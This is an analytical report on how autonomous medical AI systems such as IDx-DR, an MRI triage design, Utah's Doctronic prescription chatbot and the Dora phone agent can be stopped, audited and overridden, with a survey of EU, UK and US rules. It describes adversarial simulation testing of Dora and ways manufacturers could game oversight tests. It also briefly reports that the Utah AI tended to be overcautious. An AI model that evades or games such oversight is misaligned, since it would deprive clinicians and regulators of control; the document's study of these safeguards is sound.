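Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and early treatment can prevent blindness. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for this damage. It was the first device the agency allowed to give a screening result without a clinician also interpreting the image. The result is either a referral to an eye specialist, if IDx-DR detects more than mild disease, or a recommendation to test again in 12 months.

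In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018), Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested the device on 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites. Staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after four hours of training. The researchers compared the device's results with those of an expert reading centre. They had decided beforehand that, to pass, the device had to detect more than 85% of patients with the disease and clear more than 82.5% of those without it.

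Of the 819 participants with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and IDx-DR detected 173 of them (87%). It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (90%). Of the 581 people it cleared in total, 25, or about one in 23, had more than mild disease. The trial deliberately included some high-risk patients, so this proportion would probably be lower in an ordinary clinic.

The FDA also imposed special controls on this type of device. Manufacturers must analyse its hazards and explain how they deal with component failures and operator mistakes that could lead to a wrong report. They must measure how much results vary between users and cameras, provide a training programme, and test whether it works. They need a protocol that defines which technical changes could significantly affect safety. The labelling must warn that the result is only a screening diagnosis and that patients need follow-up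 care.

The trial provided evidence on one kind of stop, in which IDx-DR gives no result because the images are too poor. This happened with 33 of the 852 participants whose images the experts could grade. Switching the device off altogether is fairly safe, because screening is rarely urgent and the clinic can send patients to an eye specialist instead.

A specialist examines patients with a positive result, so false alarms are likely to come to light, but nobody has to check the negative results, which include all the missed cases. The special controls do not require clinics to have a sample of negatives read again, so a clinic whose camera slowly deteriorated might not notice that it was missing more disease. The limits on use help somewhat by excluding patients who already have symptoms such as persistent vision loss, who should see a specialist whatever the software finds.

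### Prostate scans that no radiologist reads

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) can show whether a man is likely to have a prostate cancer that needs treatment, but many hospitals are short of radiologists to read the scans. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) examines a design in which AI would read some scans without a radiologist. When the model is confident that there is no significant cancer, its answer is the final diagnosis. Uncertain negatives and likely cancers go to a radiologist. The paper cites a 12.5% cut in radiologists' workload from this kind of sorting.

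This is a legal case study and includes no clinical results, but it describes the controls in useful detail:

- Staff can override the AI and send any scan to a radiologist, for example if the image is blurred.
- The log records the AI's decision and confidence, the model version, the scanner settings and anything users did.
- Radiologists reread a random sample of the scans that the AI cleared.
- Urologists and pathologists report significant disagreements they come across later.
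- If the AI starts missing cancers with one scanner setting, the hospital switches off automatic clearance for that setting and sends those scans to radiologists.

The last control is a good example of a narrow stop. The hospital keeps the benefit of the AI elsewhere, and the safe state is the care it provided before. But the hospital needs enough radiologists to read the extra scans.

A random sample can miss rare errors here too. Suppose a hospital takes 8,000 scans a year and the AI clears one in eight, or 1,000. Radiologists reread 100 of these. If the AI has missed ten cancers, the sample will include one of them on average, but it has about a 35% chance of including none. Reports from urologists would not reveal the missed cancers quickly, because a man whose scan is clear may not see a urologist again for years. The hospital would therefore have to keep its logs for much longer than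 the legal minimum of six months that Shojaei and colleagues mention.

A better test before deployment would be to run the AI silently while radiologists read every scan. The hospital could then count the cancers among all the scans the AI would have cleared, and follow those patients to find cancers the radiologists missed too.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI chatbot made by the American company Doctronic. The law normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe, but the state waived this requirement under a programme for testing AI. The service costs $4 and covers 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

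Patients prove their identity and photograph their pill bottle or its label. The software compares this information with a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances such as opioids. If the case is complex or the information conflicts, it must refer the patient to a doctor.

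The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, relaxes medical review in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

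The state seems to have tightened the first phase since then. Deseret News (2026) reported in April that the system had to complete at least 250 renewals in each of nine drug classes before moving to the next phase. This change is sensible because 250 renewals of blood-pressure tablets would be little evidence that renewing antidepressants is safe. But if doctors found no dangerous renewal among 250, the true rate in that class could still be as high as 1.2%, by the rule of three.

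Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a doctor. In phase two a doctor reviews the renewal only afterward, but this may still help the patient because many of these drugs do harm gradually. A doctor who finds a mistake within days can often correct it in time.

#### The medical board objects

The state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after the agreement. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately. State officials refused the next day. They replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that they could modify or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

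That is a good answer about phase one, but the board was mainly worried about later phases. The American College of Physicians raised the same concern and argued that high agreement between the AI and its reviewers does not by itself show that the AI is safe to use alone. An AI that agrees with doctors 97% of the time might be overcautious in the other 3% of cases, or it might be renewing drugs that are harming people. Automation bias may also inflate the agreement rate.

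The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but it sets no pass marks. Doctronic also does not start tracking how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor until phase two, when the AI is already sending renewals to pharmacies without prior review. It would be safer to test these routes to a doctor in phase one, for example by sending pharmacists some simulated renewals with obvious errors.

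#### Results so far

The first results were reassuring but limited. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor, TechTarget reports. According to slides the State of Utah prepared for the medical board, clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as with each other, and the AI tended to be too cautious. The state removed one drug from the list. In an early update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, which the office thought unlikely to harm typical users.

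*Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) gives later figures, drawing on records obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project. From January to September, patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Doctronic reports 97% agreement between the AI and doctors, and no adverse events. However, in 13 of the reviewed renewals, both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI and had safety concerns. If the AI completed all 13, they make up more than 2% of its completed renewals. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the company's data for the state.

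Fierce Healthcare reported in August 2026 that the pilot was still in phase one. If each of the nine classes needs 250 completed renewals, the total is 2,250, which would take nearly three years at the pace of the first nine months. The agreement was for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. In November 2026, after the original 12 months had passed, Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available.

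So far, Utah has tested an AI that doctors supervise and has started similar pilots with other companies. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that two large health systems have signed on.

#### What the AI cannot see

The most serious weakness concerns referral. Some drugs on the list are safe only with regular blood tests, including levothyroxine for thyroid disease and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, who point out that public documents do not show that the AI can see laboratory results or doctors' notes, and that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The chatbot is supposed to ask patients whether they have had the right tests, but they may not remember, or may not know that a result was abnormal.

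In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined whether to require access to patients' health records (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026). It compared the AI with ordinary practice, in which doctors often have incomplete information too. Its later slides for the medical board list better requirements for health records among the improvements to the pilot.

The auditing arrangements are mixed. Doctronic promised to log every decision point, and it sends the state monthly reports with agreement rates and a random sample of cases. But the state also exempted the AI from the usual duty to keep a medical record for each patient and make it available to them, so a patient who suffers harm may have trouble finding out what the AI asked and why it renewed the drug.

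Either side can stop the whole service at any time by ending the agreement. Stopping it could harm patients, because the list includes blood thinners such as apixaban, and a patient who suddenly runs out has a higher risk of stroke. A safety case would need a plan for patients whose requests are in progress when the service stops.

### Dora: advice that nobody can take back

Dora, an automated caller made by the British company Ufonia, telephones patients before and after operations to ask about symptoms and answer questions. After cataract surgery, for instance, it may tell a patient how long to avoid swimming. *Shipping AI to a Million Patients Without an A/B Test* (Joselowitz, 2026) reports that Dora had made about 200,000 clinical calls at 20 British hospitals, and that Ufonia had contracts to reach a million patients over the following two years.

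Joselowitz, an engineer at Ufonia, says the company cannot test a new version by releasing it to a few patients and withdrawing it if something goes wrong. A rollback changes only later calls, and patients who have already heard bad advice may act on it. The company therefore has to gather most of its safety evidence before any patient hears the new version.

Ufonia first works with clinicians to list hazards, such as Dora missing sudden vision loss or severe pain, inventing an answer to a medical question, or ignoring a patient's distress. It then tests Dora with a system called MATRIX, in which one language model plays a patient, following a script designed to provoke a hazard, and another judges whether the hazard occurred. Members of the public compared these conversations with real ones, and in three of four sets most of them thought the simulated patient was more realistic.

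The safety case also needs evidence that the automated judge is accurate. In a test on 240 artificial conversations, of which 160 contained hazards, the judge detected 99.9% of the hazards. Its overall score, an F1 of 0.96, implies that it also wrongly flagged about 13 of the 80 safe conversations. That is a reasonable trade, because a false alarm only takes some of a reviewer's time. But if one real call in 100 were hazardous and the judge had the same error rates, it would raise about 16 false alarms for every true one.

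A judge also can look only for hazards that someone has thought of, and moving from text to speech created new ones. For example, a patient may interrupt Dora's safety advice with a question, and Dora may answer it without finishing the advice. Every sentence in the transcript could look correct even though the patient never heard the most important one.

A version of Dora that passes in simulation moves to user testing, then to clinician-supervised calls with real patients, and finally to monitored use. Ufonia gives Dora more independence as the evidence accumulates. Britain has proposed a similar staged approach to authorising medical AI.

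Dora's safety case is stronger on auditing than on stopping or overriding. Ufonia links every call, test, judgement and version of Dora's instructions to the hazard it concerns, so an investigator could trace a missed symptom back to the tests that should have revealed the problem. Joselowitz says much less about what happens when a live call goes wrong. A fuller case would report how often Dora hands over to a person when it should, how long the patient then waits, and what happens if the line goes dead during urgent advice. It would also need the rate of missed hazards in real calls, since the 99.9% figure from artificial conversations may not carry over to patients with poor hearing or unusual symptoms.

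### The four systems compared

| | Stopping | Auditing | Overriding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Gives no result if images are poor; the clinic can return to specialist screening | FDA requires software and hazard documentation, but no rereading of negatives | Specialists examine positives; negatives stand until the next test | Trial of 900 people, mainly on accuracy |
| Prostate MRI design | Hospital can switch off automatic clearance for one scanner setting | Detailed logs; random rereading of cleared scans | Uncertain scans go to a radiologist, and staff can send others | Legal case study, no clinical results |
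| Doctronic in Utah | State or company can end the pilot at any time | Decision logs and monthly reports, but no duty to keep a patient record | Doctors review every renewal in phase one; patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor later | Nine months of supervised use; independent review under way |
| Dora | A new version must pass simulation before release; nobody can withdraw advice already given | Each call and test is linked to a hazard | Clinicians supervise early calls; less is known about handover later | Simulations, staged clinical testing and about 200,000 calls |

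Developers and regulators have tested the accuracy of these systems more than the safeguards that substitute for override. Of the four, IDx-DR has the best evidence of accuracy and Dora has the most systematic search for hazards. None has a published measurement of how many errors get past its limits, referrals and samples combined. In a safety case, that figure would replace the rate at which a clinician catches errors.

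### Should any autonomous diagnosis be final?

Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, argue that no autonomous AI diagnosis should be "final and unreviewable". They want every system to let patients and clinicians request human review before anyone acts on the result. A health service should not deploy a system, however accurate, unless a patient or clinician can stop an output from taking effect until a person has reviewed it.

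Brown and Yamoah take their examples from sub-Saharan Africa. In Tanzania, software reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in places that have no trained reader. Patients are not told that AI has analysed their X-ray, and they have no formal way to ask a person to check it. If the software misses the disease, the patient goes home untreated and may infect others. Brown and Yamoah found similar gaps in eye and tuberculosis screening in Zambia and in health chatbots in Ghana. They present their principles as hypotheses for others to test, and have no data on how often patients would ask for a review or what it would cost.

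The main objection to compulsory review is that it removes the benefit of an autonomous system. Shojaei and colleagues argue that having an expert check every prostate scan would defeat the purpose of sorting them, and they doubt that the experts would stay vigilant. Doctronic's founders argue more broadly from the shortage of doctors. Axios quotes their view that the greatest risk is "continuing to rely on a system that cannot meet current or future demand".

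This objection can be strong. Suppose a district screens 1,000 people for tuberculosis, of whom 20 have it, and its only trained reader has time for 200 X-rays. Software working alone finds 18 of the 20 cases. If the reader had to check every X-ray before anyone got a result, only 200 people would be screened. Even a perfect reader would find about four cases, 14 fewer than the software. It would be much better for the software to screen everyone and for the reader to check the 200 X-rays it classified with the least confidence, which might catch one of the two cases it missed.

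But the objection is weaker when enough clinicians are available. A city hospital with time to read all 1,000 X-rays would lose money by reviewing them, but nobody would go undiagnosed. Utah is somewhere in between. Most of its counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas, according to Doctronic's proposal to the state. Yet the pilot received only eight or nine requests a day in its first nine months, which one doctor could easily review. Review may become a bottleneck if the service grows, but there is no sign yet that it is keeping patients from their medicines.

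The AI also has to be compared with the care that patients would otherwise receive. Doctronic points out that doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If that is the alternative, a chatbot that asks about side effects every time might be safer. But the alternative can also be an appointment, and Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's medical board, told the Associated Press that patients' medical history or situation has often changed when they come back after six months. Both descriptions are probably accurate for some patients, so a trial would have to compare the AI with ordinary care, including the appointments that patients would skip if the AI renewed their prescription.

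Brown and Yamoah's rule requires someone to be available to review a case when a patient or clinician asks, which takes far less time than checking every case. Much of the dispute disappears if "reviewable" is understood this way. Even in the Tanzanian example, a clinic could tell patients that software read their X-ray, and could reserve some of the human reader's time for those who want a second opinion. A clinic with no reader could send the image to another town, though a patient with worrying symptoms should not have to wait for the reply before having further tests.

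A right to review still gives patients little protection against missed disease. The two people with undetected tuberculosis would have been told that their X-rays were clear. Like the 25 people whom IDx-DR wrongly cleared, they would have had little reason to ask for a second opinion. Health services therefore need to look for these errors themselves by rereading a sample of negative results and inviting people back if their symptoms persist. The sample should be largest in the first months and after every new version. For decisions that are hard to reverse, such as stopping treatment for a serious illness, it makes sense to require a person's approval every time, even where clinicians are scarce.

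## What regulators in Europe, Britain and the United States require

From August 2028, most AI medical devices sold in the European Union will need automatic logs, a way to override the output and a stop that ends in a safe state. British device law does not list such requirements, although the NHS in England expects a safety case for every health IT system it uses. The United States has no general requirement for these controls or for a safety case, and the FDA reviews products one at a time. None of the three sets a general pass mark, such as a minimum share of wrong outputs that clinicians must catch.

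### Three articles of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI medical device is high-risk if European device law requires a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a member state, to assess it before sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing concludes that the vast majority of AI devices are high-risk, including software that reads scans or advises on treatment. Some devices in Class I, the lowest risk class, are not, because their manufacturers self-certify them.

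Article 12 of the EU AI Act supports auditing by requiring that high-risk systems can record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks, notice substantial changes and monitor how the systems work in practice. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, and not for medical devices. On a literal reading, a manufacturer could comply with logs that omit what appeared on the clinician's screen, which an investigator can seldom recover from anywhere else.

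Manufacturers and hospitals must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would have been too short in the earlier example of the missed lung cancer. A suitable period for cancer detection is surely several years, but each hospital has to work this out for itself.

Article 14 covers stopping and overriding. The manufacturer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", those people must be able to:

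- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Without the words "in a safe state", a manufacturer could comply with the Act by providing a stop button that cut off a patient's vasopressor. The manufacturer may build these measures into the product or specify them for the hospital to carry out.

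Article 26 applies to deployers, here hospitals and clinics. A hospital must follow the manufacturer's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the hospital has reason to think the system is dangerous even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the manufacturer and the authorities. Of the three articles, only this one requires someone to stop a system rather than just be able to stop it.

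Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, but only for uses on a separate list, which includes recruitment and credit scoring. Most medical devices are not on that list, though it covers software that classifies emergency calls or triages emergency patients. The requirement would therefore apply to a system like the one in the Welsh ambulance project if an EU country used it.

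### A postponement with a loophole

The duties were due to apply to AI medical devices from August 2027. On 24 July 2026 the EU published Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the date to 2 August 2028. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), systems on the separate list must comply from 2 December 2027.

The new regulation does not exempt medical devices, although some commentators have reported that it does. The confusion probably comes from the negotiations, in which the European Parliament wanted to move medical devices from Section A of the Act's first annex to Section B. Products in Section A must meet the high-risk requirements directly, while those in Section B meet them only through their own sector's rules. The final text moved only machinery to Section B.

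One reason for the delay is that the technical standards and the arrangements for checking compliance are not ready. The European Commission had proposed that the duties start only after it confirmed that standards were available, but Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates. If the standards are late again, manufacturers will have to comply with Article 14 in 2028 without an agreed way to test whether they do.

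A grace period weakens the rules further. A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline may keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy an AI device in 2030 that lacks the kind of stop Article 14 describes. The rule also gives manufacturers a reason to avoid significant changes to an old design, even ones that would make it safer.

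Until August 2028, the main law on these devices is the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) of 2017. It requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, including those from foreseeable mistakes in use and from single faults. A device that delivers drugs must be able to prevent or signal a dangerous dose. Manufacturers must also monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents.

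The MDR has no general article on automatic logs, on overriding an output or on stopping in a safe state. A notified body can ask about all of these when it reviews a manufacturer's risk analysis, but it has no specific rule to cite. The MDR also puts few duties on a hospital that buys a device and uses it as intended, so a hospital that never checks whether its staff catch the AI's errors is unlikely to be in breach.

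### Would a new device law replace the AI Act's rules?

The argument over Section B has moved to a revision of the MDR, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025 as COM(2025) 1023. The proposal would make device law the main framework for medical AI, and the AI Act would apply only to a limited extent. Notified bodies would check any AI-specific requirements as part of their ordinary assessment.

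RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the European Commission's proposal. The proposal can become law only if the full Parliament and the member states agree on a text. If they don't agree in time, the AI Act's duties will apply directly from August 2028.

Industry groups such as MedTech Europe and Germany's BVMed want a single set of rules. Their case is reasonable on paperwork, because the AI Act and device law both cover risk management, technical documentation and monitoring after sale. The Digital Omnibus allows the European Commission to lift requirements that duplicate device law, but until it does, manufacturers have to satisfy both. Documenting the same risk twice leaves a small company with less money for testing.

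The TÜV association, which represents German testing and certification companies, objects to taking devices out of the AI Act's direct rules. A good argument for its position is that the Act's requirements already exist, whereas someone would still have to write the rules that replaced them.

The European Commission has until August 2028 to write the Act's design requirements, including Articles 12 and 14, into machinery law. It does not have to carry over Article 26, which is in a different part of the Act. If medical devices followed the same route, manufacturers would still have to provide logs and a stop, but hospitals might have no duty to appoint competent people to use them. A single framework would be an improvement only if it also kept the duties on hospitals.

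### Britain: safety cases now, "L-plates" later

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates AI devices in Great Britain under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 and in Northern Ireland under EU device law. The 2002 regulations have no equivalent of Articles 12 and 14 of the EU AI Act. In England, the NHS standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 partly fill this gap, because a safety case can treat a failed stop or a missed error as a hazard. But the people who write the case decide which hazards to include, and many hospitals have no safety case.

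Some products get little outside scrutiny before they reach a hospital. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that manufacturers register many AI products as Class I on their own declaration, which leaves others with a limited understanding of the risks. Software that only transcribes or summarises consultations for a clinician to review is not a medical device under the current British rules. For such products, the hospital may be the only party outside the company that assesses safety.

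In September 2025 the MHRA set up an independent group to advise on reform. That group, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), published its report on 10 September 2026, with 44 recommendations. The report's main conclusion is that regulators should follow an AI product throughout its working life instead of relying on one approval at the start.

#### Learner plates for new models

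The best-known proposal is staged authorisation, which the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to the L-plates that learner drivers in Britain must display. A hospital would first use a new model under close supervision and within tight limits. The model would receive fuller authorisation once use in practice had shown that it was safe and worked well.

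The early stages would take place in hospitals that can show "AI readiness", meaning the technology, governance and skills to use AI safely. The National Commission's *Summary minutes* (2026) for March record a discussion about accrediting such hospitals. Members agreed that "AI readiness" and "novel" AI needed definitions first. They also noted that the scheme should not reduce manufacturers' responsibility for proving that their systems are safe and improve patients' outcomes.

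Choosing well-prepared hospitals protects the first patients but makes the results harder to apply elsewhere. In the American trial of kidney alerts, the extra deaths occurred in the two non-teaching hospitals. If a similar system had been tried under supervision only in the four teaching hospitals, it would have passed. A staged scheme therefore needs at least one stage in ordinary hospitals while the system is still supervised.

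#### Sharing the responsibility

The National Commission also wants to divide responsibility more clearly. It says a manufacturer's sales contract with a hospital should set out which risk controls each will provide. The properties in a safety case could readily be divided this way. For a sepsis system, the contract could make the manufacturer responsible for a stop that leaves the infusion running, and the hospital responsible for having a doctor available to take over.

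Without such an agreement, responsibility tends to fall on whoever used the system last. AI companies at a discussion held by the trade body techUK warned that clinicians could become "liability sinks", blamed for errors that the system's design helped to cause. Lawyers, regulators and medical defence organisations raised a similar concern at a separate meeting, according to research the National Commission published before its final report. Clinicians often cannot see how a system performs or when it has changed, so they have little basis for deciding whether to rely on it.

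Other recommendations include regular performance reports from manufacturers, fines for those that break the rules, and public safety information that patients can search. The companies at the techUK meeting also suggested building logging into AI products and linking incident reports to hospital record systems. They thought the Yellow Card scheme, through which people in Britain report problems with medicines and devices, was poorly suited to AI. A doctor who reports a single wrong answer cannot know whether the system has made the same mistake in other hospitals.

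#### What the public wants

The National Commission gathered views from more than 12,000 people. Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* describes the Commission's most detailed exercise, workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. Participants put accuracy first, and generally expected an AI tool to be at least as good as the relevant clinician would be with enough time. They saw human oversight as an important safeguard, especially for diagnosis, and wanted regulators to be able to intervene when problems arose.

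Larger surveys gave similar results. When the Health Foundation, a British charity, asked people to choose between safeguards and benefits such as speed, they preferred safeguards by about 70% to 30% (Social Care Today, 2026). In another survey, of 2,214 adults, respondents found every use of AI less acceptable without human oversight. Unpaid carers in a small focus group asked for ways to stop a system.

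In an open call for evidence, 77% of the patients and members of the public who responded thought the current rules too loose or somewhat loose, while 65% of industry respondents thought them too restrictive or somewhat restrictive. The exact percentages are unreliable because only 761 people and organisations responded, and they chose to take part. But the gap is large enough to suggest that no reform will satisfy both groups.

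These studies show that people want human oversight, but they don't show that it works. In research from King's College London, 55% of people said that if an NHS-approved AI disagreed with a doctor's diagnosis, a second doctor should review the case before anyone made a decision. Only 7% would follow the AI because it might be more accurate. But the share who trusted a doctor more than AI to predict strokes fell from 58% to 45% when the doctor was at the end of a long shift. A regulator that took these views seriously would test oversight with tired staff as well as rested staff.

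#### The government's response

On 6 October 2026 the UK government accepted all 44 recommendations, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports that the government will "explore" staged authorisation, which falls short of a commitment to introduce it. The MHRA promised draft guidance on changes to AI devices by December 2026, and a consultation in 2027 on which software counts as a device and how risky it is. A timetable for all the recommendations is due by spring 2027.

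The MHRA also opened applications for the third phase of its AI Airlock programme, which will look at how to monitor AI devices after hospitals start using them.

Separate draft regulations would let manufacturers get planned software changes approved in advance. Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime* adds that manufacturers would have to keep technical documents for ten years, or 15 for implants. These documents would help an investigator find out how a company designed and tested a version, but not what the system showed a doctor about a particular patient, because the rule doesn't cover logs of individual cases.

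### The United States: product reviews and exemptions

The FDA has no general rule like Article 14. It asks for a safety case in its infusion pump guidance, but not for devices in general. A manufacturer usually has to show that a new device is safe and effective, or as safe and effective as one already on the market, before selling it. Binding requirements about lost connections, faults or user training apply only to particular types of device, such as automated insulin dosing systems and the eye test IDx-DR.

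In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life cycle. It recommends that manufacturers describe how much the device automates, how users interact with it, what could go wrong if they misunderstand its output, and how well it works for different groups of patients. It also encourages manufacturers to plan how they will monitor performance after sale. A manufacturer could use this structure to present evidence that a device can be stopped, audited and overridden. But the guidance is not binding, and it sets no target for how often users should catch errors.

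The FDA mostly regulates manufacturers and has little say over how a hospital uses a device. But hospitals must report to both the FDA and the manufacturer any death that a device may have caused, and must report serious injuries to the manufacturer. Those reports depend on someone connecting the harm to the device, which is unlikely if nobody knows the hospital used AI.

#### Approving changes in advance

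A manufacturer normally needs new clearance before it makes a significant change to a device, which is impractical for software that developers retrain every few months. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes a manufacturer intends to make. The manufacturer can then release those updates without another application if it follows the plan.

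The plan has three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The FDA finalised its guidance for AI devices on 3 December 2024. RAPS (2024) reports that the final version has a new section on version control, which should help auditors.

Britain's MHRA and Canada's regulator also support such plans and published five principles for them jointly with the FDA. British device law does not yet formally provide for the plans.

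Change plans can improve safety because they let manufacturers fix faults quickly, but the testing protocol may cover only the model. Suppose a plan allows a retrained version to replace the old one whenever it is more accurate. The new version could pass even though staff, who now see fewer errors, check its output less carefully. The protocol could therefore require the manufacturer to repeat the override test after any large gain in accuracy, and the stopping test after any change to the software that controls a device.

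#### Software that escapes review

Some decision support is not a medical device at all under American law. A 2016 statute, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes software that meets four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images or signals from devices such as heart monitors;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines;
- it supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease;
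- it enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on this exemption. Among other changes, it became more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

The exemption makes sense for many products. The FDA could not review every program that reminds a doctor about an allergy or looks up a treatment guideline, and trying to would cause delays that do more harm than good. For more complex software, though, the fourth condition makes the ability to override a recommendation a reason not to examine the product, when the manufacturer should have to demonstrate that ability.

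The condition requires that clinicians be able to review the basis of a recommendation, but not that they actually do so. In the London sepsis simulation, doctors paid little attention to the explanations on the screen, even when the advice was dangerous. A developer might avoid device regulation by adding an explanation that doctors could use but rarely do. A hospital that buys such software should run its own test with planted errors, because the FDA may never have seen any evidence on whether clinicians use the explanations.

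### Four ways to write the requirement

A regulator could require controllability in four main ways. The table applies each to a system that advises doctors on sepsis drugs.

| Type of rule | Example | Main cost | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design rule | The screen must have a control that stops the advice and leaves the infusion running. | Engineering work, but little testing | Provide a control that staff cannot find or have no time to use |
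| Performance test | Doctors must reject at least 90% of planted hazardous doses. | Clinicians' time, again for each major version | Plant obvious errors, or repeat the test until it gives a pass |
| Full safety case | The manufacturer and hospital must argue, with evidence, that every hazard is under control. | Specialists to write the case and others to challenge it | Leave out awkward hazards and bury the reader in paper |
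| Staged permission | Three hospitals may use the system under supervision, and others may join if it meets set targets. | Supervisors' time and slower access for patients | Start with easy patients, or move on when the time is up |

#### Is Article 14 too vague to test?

Article 14 is mostly a design rule. Critics often say that nobody can test whether a product meets it, and they are partly right. One notified body might accept a button, a training slide about automation bias and a page in the manual, while another might ask for a trial with planted errors. Both could say they had checked whether people could oversee the system "effectively".

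Some parts of the article are much easier to test than others. An engineer can press the stop button during a simulated infusion and see whether the patient stays safe. Whether someone will "remain aware" of automation bias is harder to test, because awareness is a state of mind. Planted errors misled even the AI-trained doctors in the Pakistani trial, so awareness is a poor substitute for measuring the share of errors that people catch. The amended Act requires manufacturers and hospitals to support their staff's understanding of AI, but it doesn't specify how much anyone must understand.

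The Act's vagueness is defensible in that no single catch rate could suit both exam-marking software and sepsis treatment. Article 9 requires manufacturers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds defined in advance, and a notified body could rely on this to ask for an override test with a pass mark. But the manufacturer chooses the threshold, at least until standards specify what is suitable. Good standards could largely solve this problem, and the delay to 2028 gives standards bodies time to include such tests.

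#### Making a test hard to cheat

A performance test is more precise, but a manufacturer can exploit chance by repeating it. Suppose doctors must catch at least 27 of 30 planted errors to pass. Doctors who catch 95% of errors in the long run will pass about 94% of the time, and those who catch 80% will pass about 12% of the time. If the manufacturer runs the test five times with doctors who catch 80% and submits only the best result, its chance of passing rises to about 48%.

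The regulator can close this loophole by requiring manufacturers to register each test before it starts and to report every result. It should also have an independent group choose the errors and keep them secret. Otherwise the manufacturer could plant doses so extreme that any doctor would notice them, or train its test doctors on the errors they will see.

A test also covers only the hazards it includes. A sepsis system could pass a test on wrong doses and still fail when it receives another patient's blood results. A safety case is better for finding such gaps because whoever writes it has to list the hazards and explain how they looked for them. Someone independent still needs to challenge it, and people who can do this are scarce. England's experience suggests that when safety cases are required but nobody checks them, most are missing.

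#### What staged permission can and cannot catch

Staged permission lets a regulator learn from real patients without exposing all of them to an unproven system. But during the first stage, supervisors correct the system's mistakes, so few patients come to harm and the system can look safer than it is. The regulator should therefore count the errors that would have reached patients without supervision, as well as injuries.

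The targets also have to be set before the first stage begins. Utah's agreement with Doctronic has stages but no targets, so the state must decide afterwards whether the results are good enough. By then, patients and politicians may have come to expect the service.

Supervision and delay can also harm patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish trial with 105,934 women in which radiologists who used AI to help read mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. If a country screens a million women a year, adopting such a system a year later could mean that about 1,400 cancers are found later or never. The trial did not measure deaths, and some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. Still, a regulator that adds a year of supervision should be able to say what it expects to learn.

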